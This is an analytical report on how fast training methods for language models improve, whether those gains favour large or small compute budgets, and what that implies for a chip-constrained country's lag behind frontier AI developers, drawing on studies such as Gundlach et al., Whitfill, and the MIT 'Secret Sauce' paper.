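The usual fits assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that the errors may not cancel out because developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

The bias can go either way. If the developers with the most resources also have the best methods, their large runs do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole gain to size. That makes k too high and the yearly saving too low. But a developer with better methods may stay ahead without a large run, in which case the fit underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the saving. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are an example of the second case. If a researcher assumed that DeepSeek and Meta had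 equally good methods, their results would suggest that eleven times the compute makes almost no difference.

Whitfill says it is hard to know whether the 2024 estimate is too high or too low, but gives one piece of evidence that it is too high. In experiments that kept the methods fixed, a model's error fell with the amount of data at an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit produced an exponent of about 0.04. Because the estimated exponential growth rate is divided by this exponent, it could be about nine times too high. Applying the same correction to the overall rate would reduce it from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×.

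The 2024 paper offers another explanation for the low exponent. Most of its models fall in a size range where the competing values are hard to tell apart. Whitfill also calls the ninefold figure a first pass. A rate of 1.1× a year is also hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, since five years at that rate would make methods only 1.6 times as efficient. Even so, in his essay Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

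Whitfill's simulations show how much a moderate bias could distort estimates of progress. He set the true rate at 45% a year and gave developers methods of varying quality. The estimated rate was only 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to use smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ. More data of the present kind would not remove the bias, so he suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random.

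### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

Scher's rate describes catching up, or how quickly the compute needed for a given capability level falls after someone has first reached it. It doesn't measure progress at the frontier, which is how far improved methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Measuring that directly would require training a very large model with old methods purely for comparison. Companies have no reason to do this, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

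There are several reasons to expect catching up to be faster:

- The first developer to reach a level often does so inefficiently, because it cares about getting there and not about the cost.
- Once a model exists, others know that its level is possible, and may learn something about how its developer got there.
- They can also use distillation, and the compute that went into the stronger model then doesn't appear in the follower's total.

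Better methods could in principle save more compute at the frontier than below it. If extra compute improves frontier models very little, a modest improvement in methods could save an enormous amount of compute. Scher raises this possibility but is unsure how strong the effect is on practical tasks. The evidence so far better fits the expectation that methods save more below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 paper that tries to separate the sources of progress, finds that better methods have their largest effects there.

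For a follower with fixed hardware, the catch-up rate is the one to use, because it gives the time until an existing capability comes within reach:

waiting time in years = log(compute needed now / compute available) / log(yearly saving)

A developer with a tenth of the compute needed to train a model would wait about nine months for better methods to make up the difference, at Scher's central estimate of 20× a year. His 80% interval gives waits from five months to more than three years. With a hundredth of the compute, these waits double. The frontier rate affects the follower only indirectly, through how far the leaders advance during the wait.

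Even the catch-up rate describes only the most efficient follower in the world. It is measured from the model that reached a given capability with the least compute at each date, so it leaves out every developer who needed more. This matters less for China than for most countries, because Alibaba and DeepSeek trained some of those models themselves.

### How much of the saving came from published methods?

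None of these rates shows how much of the saving comes from published methods. Researchers can use a model's score, date and training compute to calculate how much less compute it took than an older one, but not why. The saving could come from a technique in a public paper, a company's private discovery, the outputs of a stronger model, or better data, which the 2024 study could not separate from better algorithms. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean that new ideas are being published steadily. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress may come from using a few older methods at larger scale.

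*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* separates improvements that developers shared from differences between them. Over the period it covers, shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The paper concludes that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary and that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

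Shared progress isn't always published, since two companies can discover the same technique separately and both keep it private. A gap between companies can also exist when the better method is public, as when Meta chose not to use mixture of experts for Llama. Still, differences this large make it unlikely that every company is training with the same published methods. A developer that relies on papers alone should therefore expect to save less compute each year than the catch-up rates suggest, though how much less can't be calculated from these studies.

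## Do better methods help small and large computing budgets equally?

The yearly rates rest on the assumption that a new method reduces the compute needed by a university group and by a frontier company by the same fraction. Two research teams have tested that assumption, and both conclude that the methods that saved the most compute over the past decade saved a much larger fraction in large training runs than in small ones. If the same is true of the methods published today, a country short of chips gains less from each paper than rivals with more chips do.

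### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). Here C is the compute that a training run would take with the old method. The new method reaches the same performance with:

C / f(C)

If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the method halves the compute every developer needs. A run of 10²⁰ operations shrinks to 5 × 10¹⁹, and a run of 10²⁴ shrinks to 5 × 10²³. If f(C) instead rises from 2 at 10²⁰ to 20 at 10²⁴, the small developer still saves half, but the large one needs only a twentieth of the original compute. Such a method is scale-dependent. The gain can also shrink as compute grows, in which case the small developer benefits more.

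Which case applies depends on how fast each method improves with compute. A language model's prediction error, or loss, usually falls along a curve of this form:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α depend on the method. If a new method has the same α as an old one, the old method needs a fixed multiple of the new one's compute to match it, however large the run. If the new method has a larger α, its advantage grows as compute increases.

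### Many small gains and two large ones

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers that pass between its layers. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×.

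The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a modern transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain only 1.33×. The researchers suspect that an old part works worse in a modern model than in its original one, so swapping parts one by one overstates what each contributed. For the same reason, a developer who multiplies the savings claimed in ten papers will probably overestimate the total.

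The total gain at this small scale was about 76×, even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The statistical fit by Ho's team implied 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The scaling exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy target and 29× at a harder one. By the fitted curve, a transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easy one. A transformer built to 2017 specifications had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the improvements made since 2017 help almost equally at every size.

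The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule, which replaced earlier advice from Kaplan's team to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer rule, rather than measuring it. By their formula, the gain is about 1.2× for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and roughly 18× at 10²⁴.

They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352×, the Chinchilla rule 3.7× and all the scale-independent changes together 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because these gains multiply, the researchers divide the credit by logarithms:

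log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Better data and tokenization, which it leaves out, may explain part of the difference.

### What a smaller budget loses

In f(C), C is the compute that the old method would have needed, which a follower never actually spends. What a follower wants to know is how much it gains on its own budget. With the fitted exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with the compute spent on the transformer as:

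gain ∝ budget^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ budget^0.39

With the exponent rounded to 0.4, a follower with an eighth of the leader's budget gets a gain about 2.3 times smaller from the same paper, since 8^0.4 ≈ 2.3. If the leader has 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a gain of 10, its effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵. The follower has 10²⁴ operations and a gain of about 4.4, so its effective compute is 4.4 × 10²⁴. The leader then has about 18 times the follower's effective compute, whereas with a constant gain it would have eight times as much.

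The 18-fold figure exaggerates the gap between the leader's and follower's models because it is measured in the compute LSTMs would need, and extra compute improved LSTMs less than transformers. On the fitted curves, a leader with eight times the follower's compute gets the removable part of the loss 13% lower than the follower's if both train LSTMs, and 18% lower if both train transformers. The new method widens the gap between their models, but not dramatically.

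### Two sizes of GPT-2

Sanderson and colleagues compare each method with its predecessor at a low and a high level of compute. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the low level but helps a lot at the high one. They base most of their classification on earlier publications. They classify the transformer (20 to 50×) and mixture of experts (7 to 11×) as compute-dependent, and rotary position encoding and layer normalization (about 1.7× each) as compute-independent. Co-author Josephson guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the past cumulative gain.

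The estimates for mixture of experts don't show that the gain rises with scale. The 7× comes from a single comparison with a dense model at equal compute per token. The 11× is the ratio of GPU-hours between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

The paper's own experiments used nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

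| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

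The two compute-dependent methods, which both simplify the attention calculation, made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. That is the direction the classification predicts, although neither method had a measured gain above 1. The larger model's figures are also slightly odd, because both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's own definition should give a gain of at least 1.

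The paper's headline gain of 3.5× from compute-independent methods comes from the smaller model. The gain was only 1.8× for a model roughly twice the size. Two model sizes so close together can't establish whether the gain shrinks or grows with the computing budget, although these two results favour small budgets. The experiments left out mixture of experts because the models were too small for it.

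### From small experiments to a national deficit

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were also tiny. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips from 2017. By the usual rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by a factor of about 65,000. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The results have also changed between versions of the paper. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes 21,400× for 2017 to 2025 from an earlier version. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have made the LSTM's curve steeper.

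The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In 2021, a separate team found that transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs when modeling speech. In the sensitivity tests, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the gain.

A bigger problem for applying this to China is that both changes are old and every serious developer has adopted them. A method published tomorrow has to beat a modern transformer, not an LSTM, and we can infer little from the past about how its gain will vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts appears to grow by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM. With an ordinary transformer as the baseline, it doesn't grow at all, assuming mixture of experts gives a constant 2× gain.

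The "smaller players" in their argument are also much smaller than a Chinese AI company. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, methods improved by only about 20× in a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to hardware. That scale is about a millionth of the compute used to train a notable 2023 model. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 250 times the largest scale in their extrapolation to 2023. By the standards of this research, DeepSeek is a large player, even if it has a tenth of an American rival's compute.

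A developer with a tenth of the compute gains less from the transformer, by a factor of 10^0.39 ≈ 2.5. At a tenth of the 2023 budget, a developer would still have gained well over 100× from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The scale dependence in these studies is therefore a real disadvantage for a follower, but far too small to make published methods useless.

The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period that the statistical fits cover. A country that can't increase its compute because its stock of chips is fixed would miss whatever part of the measured progress depended on that growth.

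Scale dependence may also make new methods harder to find. Josephson argues that the most valuable ones look unpromising in small tests, so developers with large clusters are more likely to discover them. Tom Davidson, who led the work that introduced the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. This disagreement matters less to a country that copies published methods, because someone else has already tested them at scale.

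### Mixture of experts

Based on older comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant 2× gain. Forethought argues that newer studies point to a larger gain that rises with compute.

The most detailed of these studies comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models to compare mixtures of experts with dense models, on budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The mixtures' gain in compute efficiency was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts, and it rose with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² operations with about 3% of the experts active. To test this, they trained a mixture of experts that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens.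 The mixture did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

That test supports the size of the gain at one scale, but not how fast the gain grows with compute. The published coefficients imply that at this sparsity it grows only as about C^0.1, where C is training compute. A developer with a tenth of the compute would therefore get a gain of roughly 5.6× instead of 7×.

The exponent is uncertain. Forethought cites another study that estimates a 20× gain at just 10²⁰ operations, far more than Tian and colleagues found. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the active parameters. It also identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants, so that the gain would hardly depend on scale.

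A small cluster may also lack the memory to hold all the experts, but V3's experts fit on 64 chips, so memory is more of an obstacle for a university than for a country.

### New optimizers

Some methods may favour the smaller budget. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They include AdamW, the long-standing default, and Muon, which DeepSeek later adopted for V4. Many earlier papers had claimed that their optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that much of this advantage came from a badly tuned baseline, since tuning a single AdamW setting in a widely copied recipe could nearly double its speed. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1× at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating from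 fitted curves, they predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if the amount of training text follows the Chinchilla rule.

Larger experiments don't support that pessimism. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens at Nvidia, and both Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. They also stayed stable when the model processed batches of up to 100 million tokens between adjustments, while AdamW's results got worse. This helps developers with very large clusters most, since bigger batches let more chips work at once. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes mixed earlier results, with one fit giving Muon up to a 2× gain and another study finding that the speedup shrinks as models grow. Muon evidently still helps at large scale, but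 researchers have not settled whether its gain rises or falls as scale increases.

The available fits give a rough idea of what a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose.

| Change of method | Source | Gain at a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.5 times smaller |
| 2017 transformer to modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | About 1.1 times smaller |
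| Dense model to mixture of experts | Tian and colleagues | About 1.3 times smaller |
| AdamW to Muon | Wen and colleagues | Possibly larger |

### Reinforcement learning

Nobody has published a comparable curve for reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. In the version that matters most here, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Forethought thinks the gain probably rises with scale, though it calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

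The main reason to expect the benefit to depend on scale is that a model must sometimes succeed before training can strengthen what worked. A thousand attempts will yield about a hundred successes if the model solves one problem in ten, but almost certainly none if it solves one in a million. Forethought also points to studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones.

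An experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning would be hard to design. Reinforcement learning comes last, so earlier choices about data and training also affect the result. Much of its value probably lies in helping with tasks unlike the training problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that improvement.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the effect is mostly a threshold or whether the gain keeps rising with compute beyond that point. If it is mostly a threshold, a country with a moderate compute deficit loses little once its models pass that threshold, as DeepSeek's had by the release of R1. If the gain keeps rising, the country loses more with each generation of models.

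## If rivals share the same methods, does the gap between them close?

If developers published every new method immediately, and each method saved the same fraction of compute on small and large budgets, a country short of chips would get the full benefit of published methods, but so would its better-supplied rivals.

### What a better method does for each side

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this situation with a simple model. A developer invests some amount of money in computing. The hardware on sale determines how many operations the money buys, and the training methods determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

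performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. A country that buys no new chips gains only from improvements in f_a.

A better training method lowers the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because methods improved and hardware got cheaper. A better method also raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest budgets. They call this the performance effect.

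Suppose a capability requires a level of performance that nobody can reach at first. After one round of improvements a large company can reach it, after another a smaller company can, and after a third an individual can. By then both companies are well past it. The largest investor therefore usually discovers new capabilities first, and everyone else gets them later. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could use DeepSeek's efficiency gains on clusters of tens of thousands of advanced chips, and that DeepSeek itself could have trained a better model with more of those chips.

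This ordering follows almost directly from the assumptions. If two developers use the same methods and more compute always helps, the one with more compute has the better model. Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that nobody changes their spending and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. When they relax these assumptions, the leaders benefit because their spending has grown fastest and they increasingly keep their methods secret, while the followers benefit from open-weight models.

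The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method now does almost nothing for the leader but still helps anyone below that level. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a content filter already catches most harmful phrases and gains little from a better language model. Steeply diminishing returns have much the same effect. But in direct competition, such as algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

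### How long is the lag?

The curves in this model are only illustrations, so they give the order in which developers reach a capability but not the time between them. An estimate of the time needs some assumptions:

- The leader has 8 times the follower's training compute.
- Better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, for both sides and at every scale.
- The leader's training compute grows 5-fold a year.
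- Both sides get each method on the same day, and capability depends only on effective compute.

The leader's effective compute then grows 3 × 5 = 15-fold a year, and the lag is the time it took to grow 8-fold:

lag = log(8) / log(15) ≈ 0.77 years, or about 9 months

If the follower's compute also grows 5-fold a year, the deficit stays 8-fold and the lag stays at 9 months, even when both sides share the same methods.

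If the follower adds no chips, the deficit after one year is 8 × 5 = 40, and the lag is log(40) / log(15) ≈ 1.36 years, or about 16 months. The lag grows by roughly another 7 months every year after that. Methods alone still raise the follower's effective compute 3-fold a year, so it reaches the leader's starting level after log(8) / log(3) ≈ 1.9 years. By then the leader has about 170 times the effective compute it started with.

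The table shows the same calculation with methods that improve 10-fold a year, and with a follower whose compute grows half as fast as the leader's.

| Yearly gain from methods | Follower's compute | Lag now | Lag after one year | Time to reach the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Grows 5× a year | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 3× | Grows 2.5× a year | 9 months | 12 months | 12 months |
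| 3× | Frozen | 9 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| 10× | Grows 5× a year | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10× | Grows 2.5× a year | 6 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10× | Frozen | 6 months | 11 months | 11 months |

Faster progress in methods shortens the lag, but it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in compute. Both sides move through the same levels faster, so each month of lag covers more progress. A 6-month lag in the lower half of the table is the same 8-fold deficit as a 9-month lag in the upper half.

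The 8-fold deficit roughly matches national totals. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, or about seven times as much in the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China's share at about 15% and all other countries outside the United States at 10%, which leaves the United States with about 75%, or five times China's share. These shares cover all AI chips and don't show how many a company uses for its largest training run.

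Growth of 5-fold a year may be slightly high, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. The result hardly changes with that figure and the slower rate for methods. The lag is then 10 months now and would be 17 months after a year without new chips.

Whether the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's matters much more. The AI Futures Project expected compute shares to stay about the same through 2027, counting smuggled and domestic chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so domestic production alone would not keep China's share stable. Time reports that Chinese language models lag by an average of seven months, which is close to what the formula gives. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because other combinations of deficit and growth would give the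 same lag.

The calculation assumes that new methods reach the follower immediately, which favours the follower. If they arrive six months late, the initial lag rises from 9 months to about 12. It also assumes that methods improve at the same rate for both sides, which favours the leader, because catching up is probably faster than moving ahead. If methods cut the compute the follower needs 10-fold a year but advance the leader only 3-fold, a follower with no new chips goes from 9 months behind to 11 in the first year, instead of 16. If the follower's rate were above 15-fold a year, as some estimates of the catch-up rate are, it would gain on the leader even without new chips. That could not last, because part of the extra saving comes from following the leader and should shrink as the follower gets close.

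### How much of the frontier comes from compute?

The arithmetic takes for granted that compute largely determines who leads. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, three MIT researchers tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation to the models' scores on the MMLU-Pro exam:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

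Here y is the share of correct answers. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how much better or worse a company does than others with the same compute. The remainder covers effects specific to one model.

Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a compute multiplier. The term for the last period is 0.69, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the compute. The developer terms compare each large company with a group of small developers, and range from 2.3× for DeepSeek to about 61× for Microsoft. They reflect good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as secret techniques. Within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as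 efficiently as one at the 10th.

At the frontier, however, the researchers attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period. These percentages depend on the baseline chosen, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5, and extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. The researchers conclude that a country is unlikely to keep a dominant position in AI without superior access to compute.

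That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The figure used instead comes from LifeArchitect, a website that estimates the size of closed models, and is about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2.

The researchers repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates and report that compute still dominates. They use 10^25.8 operations for DeepSeek-V3, the best remaining model. This matches 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, which counts all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones. Counting only the active ones gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, 18 times fewer and only about 4 times Llama 2's compute.

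V3 scores about 1.8 higher than Llama 2 in log-odds. (The paper lists a total of 2.5, but its components add up to 1.2.) The researchers credit compute with 1.5 of the improvement. With the lower, corrected figure and the same slope of 0.79, compute contributes only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter. A full correction would require refitting the equation, since the same error may affect other mixture-of-experts models. The error probably also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

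Other limits of the study matter more now than when its data ended. The researchers calculate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which leaves out reinforcement learning. They also excluded ten reasoning models because their data don't cover the compute such models use while reasoning. With those models included, frontier progress depends somewhat less on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. One exam is also a narrow basis for a claim about the frontier. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share drops to 73 to 75%, and shared progress is worth 11× instead of 7.5×.

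The study supports the view that frontier developers advanced largely by using more compute, but the estimate of 80 to 90% is too precise and possibly too high. The 41-fold range within companies is much wider than an 8-fold deficit, so a follower's best model can match an average one from the leader. But the leader can also pick its best model, and some of the measured range must come from errors in the compute figures.

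### The case for convergence

More compute could matter a great deal up to now and still matter less and less in future. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the best models. They apply the usual scaling curve for loss to each developer's effective compute, C:

gap in loss = A × C_small^(−α) − A × C_large^(−α)

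Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the gap between them eventually does too. It widens at first because the leader's loss falls faster, then narrows once that loss has little room left to fall.

In their main example, both developers start with $1,000 of compute and α is 0.155. Better methods raise both developers' effective compute 2.8-fold a year, and cheaper hardware raises it another 1.4-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. By their formula, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years, at a loss difference of 0.20. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the leader then uses more than 300,000 times as much compute as its rival. With an older estimate of 0.057 for α, the gap peaks only after about a decade.

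Their model is consistent with the lag arithmetic. The small developer is about 1.6 years behind at the peak and 4.8 years behind after ten years. The lag keeps growing while the gap in loss shrinks, because each later year of progress reduces loss by less.

Convergence also takes longer for a country with no new hardware. The small developer in the example spends a fixed amount of money, which buys more computing power every year, while this country's chips stay the same. Suppose it starts with an eighth of the leader's compute. With the same α and the growth rates used earlier (3× for methods, 5× for the leader's compute), the gap in loss widens for 2.3 years and returns to its original size about 6.7 years after the start. By then the country is nearly five years behind the leader.

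The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model on MMLU-Pro with the best one available for between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed considerably. But a model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to train, since a company can spend heavily on training a small model or use a larger one to teach it. To compare models by training budget, they had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. Those data were inconclusive, though the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

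The study of 809 models offers better support. Among large companies' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for those with below-median compute, but only 0.47 for those above the median. This fits diminishing returns, although each group has just 61 models. Errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and they are probably worst for the largest models.

National comparisons seem to show convergence too. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. These figures may not be on the same scale, since one is in percentage points and the other in per cent. China was also adding chips during those years, so the change doesn't show how much shared methods contributed.

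### Gaps that close on one measure and grow on another

An exam score can't exceed 100%, so two improving models will end up with similar scores whatever their compute. With the slope of 0.79, eight times the compute raises a score of 50% to 67%. The same eightfold increase raises 85% only to 92%, and 95% only to 97.5%.

A year after the paper on convergence, members of the same MIT group qualified its conclusion. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap closes in the long run on any measure with an upper limit, if performance never falls as compute rises and the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, an extremely slow rate.

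Many capabilities can be measured both ways. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and a better one in 0.1%. On single steps they score 99% and 99.9%, which look nearly equal. On a task of 100 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. If users accept a 50% success rate, the first can manage tasks of about 69 steps and the second about 693. Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that the length of task a model can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step.

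They also argue that the error rate itself falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.155, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute makes 8^0.155 ≈ 1.38 times as many errors, however rare errors become. That ratio stays constant if both sides add compute at the same rate, but rises to about 1.8 after a year in which only the leader adds compute.

To illustrate the difference, Fogelson and colleagues use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. They compare the frontier with an imaginary developer whose spending stays fixed after GPT-4's release in March 2023. In their formula, the frontier's lead in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years, then falls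 to about 3 points after ten. Between those two points, the frontier's time horizon grows from about 6 times the other developer's to more than 200 times. They describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

The right measure depends on what a country wants the model for. If a capability becomes useful or dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the follower eventually reaches that threshold and chip restrictions only delay it. In the example with an 8-fold deficit and no new chips, the delay for anything the leader can do today is 11 months to 1.9 years. Chip restrictions can have a lasting effect where further improvement always remains useful or where the result depends on beating an opponent. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit and the ability to adapt to active defenders.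 In both cases, a model that matches last year's frontier may still lose to this year's.

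## How fast do published methods spread, and what stays unpublished?

The lag calculations mostly assumed that a follower gets each new method on the same day as the leader. In practice, the follower faces three delays. The inventors may publish late or not at all. Once a paper is out, other engineers need time to build a working copy. The follower then has to put the method into its flagship, the best model it offers, which can mean waiting for its next large training run.

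These delays add less to the lag than their own length. Take the earlier example, in which the leader has 8 times the compute, methods improve 3-fold a year and the leader's compute grows 5-fold a year. If the follower always works with methods that are d years old, its effective compute is smaller by a factor of 8 × 3^d, so:

lag = log(8 × 3^d) / log(15)

Each month of delay adds log(3) / log(15) ≈ 0.4 months to the lag, so a year of delay lengthens it from 9 months to 14. If methods improve 10-fold a year, each month of delay adds about 0.6 months.

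### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the weights private. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up. He wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replication only if its developers trained it from scratch with GPT-3's architecture and it scored within 2% of the original.

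By that standard, replication took 23 months. Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, barely qualified. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried and failed. But DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be.

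For everyone else the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81). More money could partly replace expertise. A developer with about $2 million for compute would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven companies had, but with $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

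Meta's final training run cost roughly $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Much of that saving came from newer chips, since the A100s that Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's V100s. A country limited to older chips would not have had this advantage.

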